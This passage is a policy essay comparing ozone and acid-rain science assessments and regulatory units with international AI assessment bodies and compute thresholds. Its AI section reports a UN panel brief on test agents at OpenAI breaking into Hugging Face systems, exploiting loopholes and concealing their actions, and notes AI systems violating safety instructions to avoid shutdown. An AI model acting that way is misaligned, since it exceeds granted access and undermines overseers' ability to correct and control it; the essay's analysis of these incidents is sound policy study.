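Meanwhile, a NASA scientist's analysis of satellite data suggested that ozone was already falling quickly over the whole planet. Other researchers suspected that the instrument was faulty. In October 1986 NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel, again with WMO and other partners, and more than 100 scientists re-examined the original data.

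The satellite compared sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere with sunlight reflected off a small plate on board. The panel found that the plate had darkened in space by an amount nobody could determine precisely, so the satellite's trend was unreliable. The panel then turned to the ground stations and checked each record for false jumps, which appear when staff recalibrate or replace an instrument. It also looked at each month separately, because the yearly average hid most of the winter loss.

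In March 1988 the panel announced that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7–3% between 1969 and 1986, and by up to about 6% in winter. It also concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Earlier that month the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had turned down a request from three US senators to stop making the chemicals. Nine days after the announcement, DuPont said it would stop. One of its own scientists had served on the panel, so the company did not have to rely solely on outsiders for the finding.

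### The three standing panels

The Montreal Protocol made assessment a routine. Under Article 6, the member states must review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and must convene panels of experts beforehand to inform the review. Members set up four panels and in 1990 merged two of them, on technology and economics. The three that remain work like this:

| | Scientific Assessment Panel | Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | Technology and Economic Assessment Panel |
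|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The ozone layer and the gases that affect it | What extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops, wildlife and materials | Which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost |
| Who appoints it | Member states appoint the co-chairs, who choose lead authors with a steering committee | Member states appoint the co-chairs, who recruit the other experts | Member states appoint the co-chairs of the panel and of its specialist committees, who choose the committee members |
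| Who writes | Hundreds of atmospheric scientists | Biologists, medical researchers and materials scientists | Engineers, chemists and economists, many from industry |
| Review | Two rounds of review by outside scientists, then a meeting to settle the summary | Review by outside scientists | Committee members review one another's drafts, and dissenters can record a minority view |
| How often it reports | Every four years | Every four years, with yearly updates | Every four years, with yearly progress reports |

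The Montreal Protocol's three assessment panels report to the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly gathering of member states, which can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new one. A working group of the same states usually discusses the findings a few months earlier. The panels' co-chairs present their results in person and answer questions, and they write a joint summary after each four-year round of assessments.

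Members can also ask the panels questions. The Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings, lists separate presentations by the science and technology panels in response to a formal decision on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The science co-chairs also bring emerging issues to the members' attention, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*. Governments don't edit the panels' answers, whereas they must approve the summary at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

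The 2026 ozone assessment shows how much checking a joint report involves. According to NOAA's timetable, the organisers circulated a discussion paper to scientists in 2024 and had teams for each chapter by early 2025. The authors wrote three drafts, and outside scientists reviewed the second in autumn 2025 and the third in April 2026. The authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. In July they met in Geneva for five days to settle the executive summary.

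The 55-page summary is now out, and NOAA expects the full report at the end of December 2026. The panel has four co-chairs, two from the United States and one each from the United Kingdom and Rwanda. Besides the usual chapters on ozone and the substances that destroy it, they commissioned work on the effects of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate.

Regular assessments also help catch problems that the treaty has missed. The previous assessment, in 2022, was the tenth. In it, scientists reported that some CFCs and related gases still used as raw materials for other chemicals were escaping in larger amounts than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). WMO reports that they also projected that, if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040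 elsewhere. Governments can compare the next report with these projections.

### Why the technology panel included industry

In 1987, companies using a chemical that a government wanted to ban knew far more than officials did about whether they could manage without it, and they had little reason to share that knowledge. Parson describes how earlier attempts to assess the alternatives failed for this reason. Experts outside industry lacked the practical knowledge, and experts inside it tended to report that replacements were years away.

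Once the first binding cuts meant that supplies of CFCs would shrink, companies needed substitutes and wanted to know what their competitors had found. Their engineers could find out by joining the technology panel's committees, each of which dealt with a use such as refrigeration, foams or cleaning solvents, but they had to contribute in return. Firms that sold substitutes were also keen to join, and they had good reason to contradict any colleague who said that no substitute for CFCs would work.

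In its first report, in 1989, the technology panel concluded that industry could cut production of the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. At the time, the treaty required a 50% cut. In 1990, members agreed that industrial countries would end production by 2000.

Cleaning solvents were the biggest surprise. Electronics companies used a CFC to remove residue from circuit boards and thought it was nearly impossible to replace. Their engineers then found that water-based cleaners worked and that many boards needed no cleaning if they were soldered differently, and some firms saved money by switching.

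Parson sees a cycle in which limits gave companies a reason to innovate, the panel publicized their results, and governments used its reports to justify tighter limits. The arrangement risked bias because some committee members worked for companies that sold the chemical under review or its replacement. The treaty deals with this through disclosure rules and by including people with opposing commercial interests. That protection is weaker where a few firms with the same interest have most of the expertise.

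### A success and a failure on acid rain

In 1983 Britain's state electricity and coal companies offered £5 million for a study of why lakes and rivers in southern Norway and Sweden had become acidic and lost their fish. The offer invited suspicion, since the electricity company was Britain's largest source of sulphur emissions and its managers had been arguing that the science was too weak to justify expensive equipment to cut them. But the companies gave the money to the Royal Society in London and its Norwegian and Swedish counterparts, which chose the projects and recruited researchers from all three countries. Sir John Mason, a former head of the British weather service, directed the programme.

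Ivan Rosenqvist, a Norwegian geologist, offered a rival explanation, that changes in land use had made the water acid, for example where heather and forest grew back on abandoned hill pastures. To test this, the researchers took cores of mud from lake beds. Each layer contains the shells of diatoms, algae whose mix of species depends on how acid the water is, so a core records the lake's acidity over time. Lakes had become acid since about the middle of the nineteenth century, and the same layers of mud contained soot from burning coal and oil. Lakes whose surroundings had hardly changed had also become acid.

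By 1986 the interim results had helped persuade the electricity company's chairman, Walter Marshall, that British emissions were contributing to the damage. That September, shortly before Margaret Thatcher visited Norway, the government approved equipment to remove sulphur at some existing power stations. The European Community was also discussing a law on power station emissions, so the study was not the only influence. The final conference in 1990 confirmed that acid rain was the main cause, which few people in the British government disputed by then.

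The United States and Canada tried something similar and failed. In August 1980 they signed a memorandum that set up joint working groups, mostly of officials and government scientists, to prepare for a treaty. President Reagan took office five months later, and his administration wanted more research before considering any emissions cuts.

The group on environmental damage agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about setting a limit on sulphate in rain. The Canadian members proposed 20 kilograms per hectare per year, which they thought would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. The Americans replied that the evidence could not support any such figure. In 1983 the group published its report with two sets of conclusions.

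The US and Canadian national academies had been the obvious choice to review the work jointly, but the US government appointed its own panel under the White House science office, and the Canadian government asked the Royal Society of Canada. Both groups of reviewers considered the problem serious, and the American panel recommended starting to cut emissions without waiting for complete knowledge. The administration did not follow that advice, and the two countries did not sign an agreement until 1991.

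The North American scientists' conclusions could affect policy more directly than those of the European scientists, who were not obviously better or less biased. The ceiling would have gone more or less straight into a negotiation already under way, so an American member who accepted it was conceding an emissions cut. Nobody in the British study had to recommend anything. The ozone panels take an intermediate approach, in which the science panel calculates how several possible policies would affect the ozone layer and leaves the choice to the member states.

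### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI. Governments that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first assessment. Its second annual edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February and covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the assessment, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the report describes the experts as having full discretion over the content.

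The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. In its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly asked for one report a year that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees fit.

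The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country, currently Bengio, and the other from a developing country, currently the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

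The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Ukrainian delegate supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who he said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The panel still includes experts from both leading AI powers, with two Americans and two Chinese scientists among its members.

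The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members wrote the report in three months, over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act.

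They also say they don't know whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies grow faster, or how much AI helps terrorists or other private groups build biological weapons. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence about whether any of them work.

The panel's preliminary report draws on the safety report, citing it on recent progress in capabilities and on the evidence dilemma. The two documents share a chair and some text, so neither independently confirms the other. If the history of ozone is a guide, this is less of a drawback than it sounds, because governments in the early 1980s suffered from too many assessments. But a government that distrusts Bengio has reason to distrust both reports.

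In September the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It examines how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The members concluded that more capable agents can become better at finding loopholes and concealing what they do. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and added that stopping these agents does not prove humans will be able to stop stronger ones.

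### The critics and the defence

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the brief's choice of case as well as its argument. They argue that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical route because OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal and weak rules. They accuse the panel of treating an ordinary failure of security and corporate oversight as a technical mystery about a machine's mind. They would rather rely on liability, which does not require agreement about catastrophe.

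In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio makes a related complaint about the preliminary report. He compares official definitions of AI since 2019. The OECD's original definition mentioned "human-defined objectives" and described systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention that people design them. He expects laws that borrow the panel's wording to repeat the omission.

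The panel can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Tucker and colleagues themselves quote the members' explanation that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices". In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Salvaggio also credits the preliminary report for a sentence attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The press release's claim that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling" is harder to defend, because the summary of the brief does not support a claim that strong.

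The two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests. An agent trained to score points is likely to use a loophole if the company leaves one open. Tucker and colleagues call this corporate misconduct and the panel calls it misalignment. A government could accept both descriptions, but they point to different remedies. If the cause is careless testing, a court can punish the company and other firms will take more care. If current training methods tend to produce agents that evade rules, a careful company could have the same problem, and holding it liable afterwards would be a poor substitute for better methods.

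When scientists blamed chlorine for ozone loss, few people took that as an excuse for the manufacturers, because the source of the chlorine was well known. A scientific finding about AI is more likely to shift responsibility from one party to another, so its wording attracts more scrutiny.

Critics also complain about how the panel works. One of Tucker and colleagues' four objections is that it is opaque. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution. The resolution does not specify how the panel should write its working procedures. At the appointment vote, the British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

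Oweke also notes that the thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. There was little time to scrutinize the annual report either. The panel describes its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the ozone scientists put their reports through two external reviews before publishing them.

The political objections conflict with one another. American officials consider the panel a step towards UN regulation, while Salvaggio thinks Bengio's concern about human extinction has shaped the panel's definition of AI, to the industry's advantage. But The Millennium Project (2026), a network of futures researchers, attributes to Bengio a remark that most members cared more about current harms, inequality and human rights. He expected the panel to leave out loss of control. The panel included it, and four months later devoted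 a whole brief to it. The incident may have changed the members' minds, or the advocates may have won the argument. The panel has not published its procedures, so outsiders cannot easily tell which.

The panel's defenders can point out that its independence was hard won. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed it. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Because governments do not approve the report line by line, none can remove an awkward sentence. But they may also feel less bound by a report they had no part in. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs present the report more modestly, as a common baseline for all governments, whether or not their countries develop AI.

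Governments outside the leading AI countries need a joint assessment most. The panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most other governments lack the staff to assess an advanced model, so without a joint assessment they have to rely on what companies tell them.

### What happens after a report

The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel's preliminary report appeared. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days and is open to governments, companies and civil society. It cannot set limits, and its two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will also consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities, for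 use in a later UN review. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform the New York meeting.

Delegates at an ozone meeting know they may have to vote on a tighter limit soon after they read the science panel's findings. They therefore ask precise questions, and their governments have an incentive to send people who understand the answers. Delegates and governments have less reason to do this for the Dialogue. The same is true of the safety report, because governments discuss it at summits that produce voluntary statements.

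The scientists are not to blame for this. The 1985 ozone assessment preceded the first global limits on CFCs, and it helped because a negotiation was already in progress. The UN panel's members recognise the gap and suggest a continuous UN platform for governments, scientists and developers, but it would only be a forum for discussion. The panel's own future is not secure either, since the General Assembly may reconsider its terms during that same review.

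### Company data and military uses

Anyone with the right instrument can measure CFCs in the air, so the ozone scientists needed little from the manufacturers, though they did want production figures. Companies gave these to an independent accounting firm, which added them up and published only the totals so that competitors could not learn each other's output. WMO still coordinates the long-term observations that the science panel relies on, as its *Expanding the Watch* describes.

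The UN panel has no such instruments and no right to demand data. Under the resolution, its task is to synthesise existing research, most of which depends on what companies choose to release. Its brief on the Hugging Face incident drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, and wider research. This is good evidence about one event, but it exists because the companies chose to share information. The panel's members note that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

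Four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large US technology companies, according to Oweke, who doubts that governments can shield the panel from the industry's influence. Parson's history suggests that industry members can be useful if they bring practical knowledge and their employers have a reason to share it. Binding cuts in CFCs gave companies that reason. AI companies face no comparable deadline, and the panel's job is to summarise published work, so for now it has the conflict of interest but gets little of the industry's practical knowledge.

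An AI version of the technology panel could ask narrower questions. For example, it could ask engineers from rival companies how they isolate agents during tests, what that costs and which methods have failed. Companies already have some reason to share this information, since a competitor's accident may bring regulation on all of them.

The UN panel's remit excludes military AI. The June 2025 draft of the resolution only noted that the commitments it built on concerned the non-military domain. By July, the draft limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the final version kept this wording. The panel interprets the limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

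Montreal Protocol members made no general exception for armed forces, which depended on halons, ozone-destroying gases that put out fires in tanks and aircraft. Specialists with military experience served on the technology panel's halon committee and helped work out which uses needed halons and where recycled stocks would be enough.

For AI, the exclusion probably made the panel acceptable to the major powers, but it also greatly limits what the panel can assess. The same agent can find software flaws for a criminal, a security firm or an intelligence service. The panel can assess what the agent can do but not how governments use it, though government use may worry a rival state most.

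### How quickly the findings age

CFC-12 lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so most of what was there in 2022 is still there in 2026. Findings about CFCs therefore stay useful for a long time, even if a report on them takes two years to write.

For AI, the UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would grow three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports, and more than a hundredfold in the four years between ozone assessments. Task length does not measure danger, but a government relying on a four-year-old assessment would know very little about current systems.

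Even a report written in three months can fall behind events. The panel's July warning that AI systems sometimes violate safety instructions to avoid being shut down relied on laboratory evidence. The agents at OpenAI were breaking out of their test environment between May and July, while the panel was still writing. By September, Bengio stressed that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He had already named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk in February, when he was asked at a meeting with ministers what had changed since the previous year's safety report, according to Digital Watch.

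To keep up with the pace, the panel published its brief unedited and promised to post updates and keep the earlier versions available. Ozone scientists do not normally do this and do not need to. Governments reading the AI briefs have to accept that some findings will need correcting, and hostile governments can quote the public corrections against the panel.

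## The units in which limits are counted

Before governments can agree to limit something, they have to agree on a unit for counting it, because each will compare its total with the others'. The unit also has to rise and fall with the harm, or a country could meet its limit and do as much damage as before. The ozone negotiators found a unit that met both requirements fairly well. On acid rain, governments began with tonnes of sulphur and later moved to a measure that followed the damage more closely but was much harder to calculate.

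### Weighted tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals

A tonne of one chemical can do far more harm to the ozone layer than a tonne of another. Chemists therefore give each one an ozone depletion potential, or ODP:

ODP of a chemical = ozone lost per tonne of that chemical ÷ ozone lost per tonne of CFC-11

CFC-11 has a value of 1 by definition. A chemical has a high value if it carries a lot of chlorine, or any bromine, and survives long enough to reach the stratosphere. These are some of the values that governments wrote into the annexes of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) and its later amendments:

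| Chemical | Typical use | ODP |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, car air conditioning | 1.0 |
| CFC-113 | Cleaning circuit boards | 0.8 |
| CFC-115 | Refrigerant blends | 0.6 |
| Halon-1301 | Putting out fires | 10.0 |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning | 0.055 |

*Article 3* of the treaty, published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), gives the method of calculation. Each government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ODP, then adds up the results within each group of similar chemicals. The five CFCs that the treaty covered from the start form one group.

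Suppose a country made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in the base year. Its total is (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 weighted tonnes. A 50% cut leaves 700, and companies can reach that number in many ways:

| Choice | Tonnes of CFC-12 | Tonnes of CFC-113 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 500 | 250 | 700 |
| Stop using the solvent | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Keep all the solvent | 300 | 500 | 700 |

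The damage to the ozone layer is the same however companies divide the allowance, so the government can leave the choice to industry. If electronics companies learn to clean circuit boards with water, refrigerator makers can use the allowance that this frees up. Companies could not trade CFCs for halons in this way, because halons are in a separate group. If the two had shared a group, a country could have kept one tonne of halon-1301 by giving up ten tonnes of CFC-12.

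The next problem was where to count. The gas in a refrigerator may not escape for twenty years, and no official can stand beside every scrapyard. Governments therefore count what enters the market:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 1,000 weighted tonnes, imports 200 and exports 300 is counted as consuming 900. The exported 300 appear in the buyers' totals, so each tonne is counted once. Sales to a country outside the treaty would not have appeared in any country's total. To close this gap, members agreed that from 1993 a seller could no longer subtract such exports. If 100 of the 300 tonnes went to a non-member, the seller's consumption would be 1,000.

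The *Montreal Protocol* doesn't count recycled chemicals as new production, or amounts that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. The second exemption relies on almost none of the gas escaping, but the scientific panel found in 2022 that leaks were larger than expected.

Members also agreed on the weights, and can change them. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Where chemists could give only a range, such as 0.02 to 0.06, governments must use the highest value, so the uncertainty counts against the producer. Some official figures are out of date. Recent assessments put the ODP of CFC-12 at roughly three-quarters that of CFC-11, but governments still count it as 1.0. This does little harm, because every government makes the same error and the totals remain comparable.

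A more serious simplification is that an ODP adds up damage over a very long time. HCFC-22 breaks down much faster than the CFCs it replaced and does most of its damage early, so its ODP of 0.055 considerably understates its damage over the first decade. Negotiators still accepted one number per chemical, presumably because a treaty with a different number for every time horizon would have been nearly impossible to administer.

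### How much acid the ground can take

A tonne of sulphur, unlike a tonne of CFC-11, does more harm in some places than in others. The first Sulphur Protocol still required every member to cut emissions by 30%. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) reports that when governments began to negotiate a replacement, they intended to require a uniform 60% cut. Hordijk and Amann both led research on acid rain at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. They object that a uniform cut makes countries spend money on reductions that protect nothing, and takes no account of what each country has already done or how much further cuts would cost it.

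The alternative was the critical load, which the second Sulphur Protocol (*Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions*, 1994) uses to set its long-term goal. A critical load is the exposure to pollution below which, as far as anyone knows, sensitive parts of the environment suffer no significant harm. Negotiators could start from what soil and water could tolerate and work back to how much chimneys could emit.

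To estimate a critical load, scientists chose something to protect, such as the trout in a lake or the roots of a spruce forest. They identified the chemical conditions that begin to harm it, for instance too much dissolved aluminium relative to calcium, and calculated how much acid could arrive each year without producing those conditions. In the simplest version, they added the acid-neutralising substances released by soil minerals to those carried in by wind-blown dust, then subtracted what trees take up and what must drain into the lake to keep it healthy. The critical load is the amount of acid that the remainder can neutralise.

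National institutes calculated the load of acid deposition that their own soils and lakes could tolerate, and a coordinating centre in the Netherlands combined the results into a map of Europe divided into grid squares. One square could contain thousands of lakes and patches of forest with very different tolerances. For each square, the protocol's first annex gives the load that all but the most sensitive 5% can tolerate.

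The choice of 95% was a political judgement as well as a scientific one. A stricter percentage would have made the target depend on a few exceptionally fragile bogs, and a looser one would have left more lakes unprotected.

### The cheapest set of cuts

Governments needed to know who should cut emissions as well as what each square could tolerate. To work out who should cut, they used RAINS, a computer model that IIASA's researchers began building in 1983. *Acidification in Europe* describes it as a set of linked models that ran on a personal computer and covered emissions, the cost of controlling them, the movement of sulphur through the air, and the effects on soils and lakes. RAINS calculated the movement of sulphur using EMEP's source-receptor matrix.

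Users could run it in two ways. They could enter a policy and see the results, or they could enter an environmental target and have the computer search for the cheapest way to meet it. The search solves one problem:

minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), such that Bⱼ + Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ × Eᵢ) ≤ Tⱼ in every square j

Cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the annual cost to country i of holding its emissions at Eᵢ, and Tⱼ is the most sulphur allowed to land in square j. The part after "such that" is EMEP's formula again, with grid squares in place of receiving countries.

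The three invented countries from the discussion of EMEP show why the answer differs between countries. Each year, 115,000 tonnes of sulphur land in country C. Suppose the target is 100,000 tonnes, and removing a tonne of emissions costs €300 in A, €500 in B and €2,000 in C, which has already made the easiest cuts.

| Country | Cost per tonne removed | Share landing in C | Cost per tonne kept out of C |
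|---|---|---|---|
| A | €300 | 5% | €6,000 |
| B | €500 | 10% | €5,000 |
| C | €2,000 | 30% | €6,667 |

B's sulphur is the cheapest to keep out of C, although B is neither the largest polluter nor the cheapest place to cut emissions. The optimum is for B to cut its emissions by 150,000 tonnes, or 38%, at a cost of €75 million a year, while A and C do nothing. B's government would probably prefer equal percentage cuts, which would require each country to cut by about 14%, at a combined cost of €86 million.

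In 1994 governments could not bring every grid square down to its critical load, because even the best available equipment would not have been enough in the worst places. They instead set a target of closing 60% of the gap between the amount that landed in 1990 and the critical load. A square that received 30 units in 1990 and could tolerate 10 would have had a target of 30 − 0.6 × (30 − 10) = 18 units.

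Hordijk and Amann report that IIASA analysed a range of scenarios from 1992 onwards. In the one that became the basis of the protocol, the share of ecosystems receiving too much sulphur fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. They put the saving over a uniform cut at several billion euros a year. The pledges, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide, varied enormously:

| Country | Emissions in 1980 | Final ceiling | Stated cut |
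|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,494 | 990 (from 2005) | 87% |
| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 980 (from 2010) | 80% |
| Sweden | 507 | 100 (from 2000) | 80% |
| Poland | 4,100 | 1,397 (from 2010) | 66% |
| Spain | 3,319 | 2,143 (from 2000) | 35% |
| Greece | 400 | 570 (from 2010) | 4% |

Germany is in the middle of the continent and burned a great deal of sulphur-rich coal, and much of the resulting acid fell on sensitive land in other countries. Greece is in the far south-eastern corner, Europe's prevailing wind blows from the south-west, and southern soils tolerate more acid than northern ones, so cutting emissions in Greece did little for Scandinavian lakes.

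Greece's ceiling of 570 is 43% above its 1980 emissions. According to a footnote, the 4% is measured from the ceiling for 2000, a level Greece had not yet reached when it signed. Greece had promised to limit the growth of its emissions, but the column of percentages made this look like a small cut.

### Doubts about the model, and departures from it

The RAINS model's cost estimates depended on forecasts of how much coal and oil each country would burn, and much of this information came from the countries themselves. Governments had an interest in these figures, because predicting high energy use or high costs might lead to a smaller required cut in emissions. IIASA's researchers went through the inputs with each country and later made them freely available online. These steps would have exposed a careless exaggeration more easily than a plausible one.

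The cost estimates also dealt mainly with cleaning fuel or smoke. A country could cut its emissions by burning gas instead of coal or by using less energy, but the model's search for the cheapest option left out these changes, so users had to enter them as a different energy forecast. Where countries switched to gas for other reasons, the model had overstated the cost of meeting their targets.

Patt's *Separating analysis from politics* examines why negotiators adopted critical loads after finding little use for cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on the damage. He finds that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties. His title suggests that they worked better partly because scientists could draw the maps while politicians argued about how much of the gap to close. But someone still had to decide which trees and fish to protect, and how many.

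Unequal cuts made these uncertainties more important. When every country cuts by 30%, no pledge depends on the soil map, but in a least-cost solution a few very sensitive squares can determine how much a country hundreds of kilometres away has to spend. Concawe, the European oil industry's environmental research body, tested this in *Acidification strategy sensitivity analysis* (1998) on a later European Union plan to close half of the remaining gap for an extra 7 billion ecu (the euro's predecessor) a year. It ruled out the most expensive measures in each country and found that only three or four grid squares in Europe then missed the target. The industry had an obvious interest in this result, but it is reasonable to ask of any least-cost solution how much of the spending depends on a few squares.

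IIASA's researchers later studied the problem themselves. With funding from the British environment department, Suutari, Amann and colleagues traced uncertainty through the whole chain in *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, published several years after governments signed the 1994 protocol.

Negotiators had a few ways of checking RAINS in the meantime. Gonzalez (2001), in *Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists two others, ASAM and CASM, among the main models used in the negotiations. IIASA says its staff quickly trained negotiating teams without technical backgrounds to question RAINS about costs and effects. Hordijk and Amann also credit the institute's funding, which came from scientific organisations in the East and the West, so nobody could easily dismiss RAINS as a Swedish or a Russian model.

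The two men describe the protocol as the model's scenario "with minor alterations". They developed RAINS, so they are not neutral, and the treaty text suggests that some of the alterations mattered. Under Article 8, members whose ceilings fall short of the cuts that the model calculated for the 60% target are to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations". Governments would hardly have needed such a clause if everyone had accepted the calculated figure. Governments also agreed to different deadlines. Germany had to reach 83% by 2000, while the United Kingdom had to reach only 50% by then and 80% by 2010. In effect, negotiators used the model's result as a starting point, and a government that wanted to do less had to explain why.

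### Four tests for an AI unit

No government has yet proposed anything like a critical load for AI, but lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed several units for measuring how advanced a system is. Experience with pollution suggests judging each unit by whether it can be measured, whether different companies' results can be compared, how easily a company could cheat, and how closely it corresponds to harm.

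| Unit | Measurable? | Comparable? | Easy to game? | Tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tonnes of CFCs | Yes, from sales and customs records | Yes | Only by hiding production | Closely |
| Training compute | Yes, even before training ends | Fairly well | Yes, by training more efficiently | Loosely, and less each year |
| Scores on capability tests | Yes, until models master the test | Only if the testers use the same method | Yes, by training on the questions | Depends on the test |
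| Length of task completed | Yes, but slow and costly for long tasks | Fairly well | Somewhat | Moderately |
| Perplexity | Yes, by the developer | Not yet | Yes | Loosely |

### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have relied most on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

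Compute has real advantages. A company plans its training runs around a budget for chips, so it knows the total in advance, and a regulator can act before the model exists. An operation in Texas is also much the same as one in Shenzhen. (Whether outsiders can check the number that a company reports is a separate difficulty.)

The weakness of compute as a unit is that developers keep learning to get the same result with less of it. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that first took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 6.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.2 × 10²⁵ after two and 7.4 × 10²⁴ after three. An equally capable model, once above both thresholds, would then be below both without any change in the laws.

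机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He disclosed in December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art. The state laws also count later fine-tuning, so some of these models may still exceed the threshold. But legislators chose 10²⁶ to catch the most advanced models, and it no longer does so reliably.

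Caputo (2025) foresaw part of the problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, before the state laws passed. The paper points out that lawmakers were assuming developers would reach higher capabilities through ever larger training runs. Companies were already turning to "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from working longer on a question when someone asks it. That work takes place after training, so a training threshold does not count it.

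In principle, regulators could weight compute as the ozone treaty weights chemicals, multiplying each operation by an efficiency factor and revising the factor regularly, as treaty members did for methyl bromide. This would be harder for compute. Methyl bromide's effect on ozone does not change, so members were only correcting their estimate of it, whereas training efficiency changes constantly and differs from one company to the next. A company's own factor is also among its most valuable secrets.

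### Test scores and task length

Governments could instead measure ability directly, which is closer to what worries them, but any single test eventually becomes too easy. The school mathematics questions in the AI institutes' first joint exercise were already too easy for the best models when the institutes used them. Once most models score above 95%, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, so a limit set as a score on that test is no longer useful.

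Researchers get round this by combining many tests into an index and replacing the easy ones. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses such an index and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2025 Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range of about 152 to 158.

The index is useful for seeing a trend, but it has no natural unit. Its spacing depends on the statistical model that Epoch's researchers chose, so the step from 130 to 140 can't be assumed to be as large, or as dangerous, as the step from 140 to 150. Although an ODP of 0.5 means half the damage, a score of 77 does not mean half the ability of a model that scores 154.

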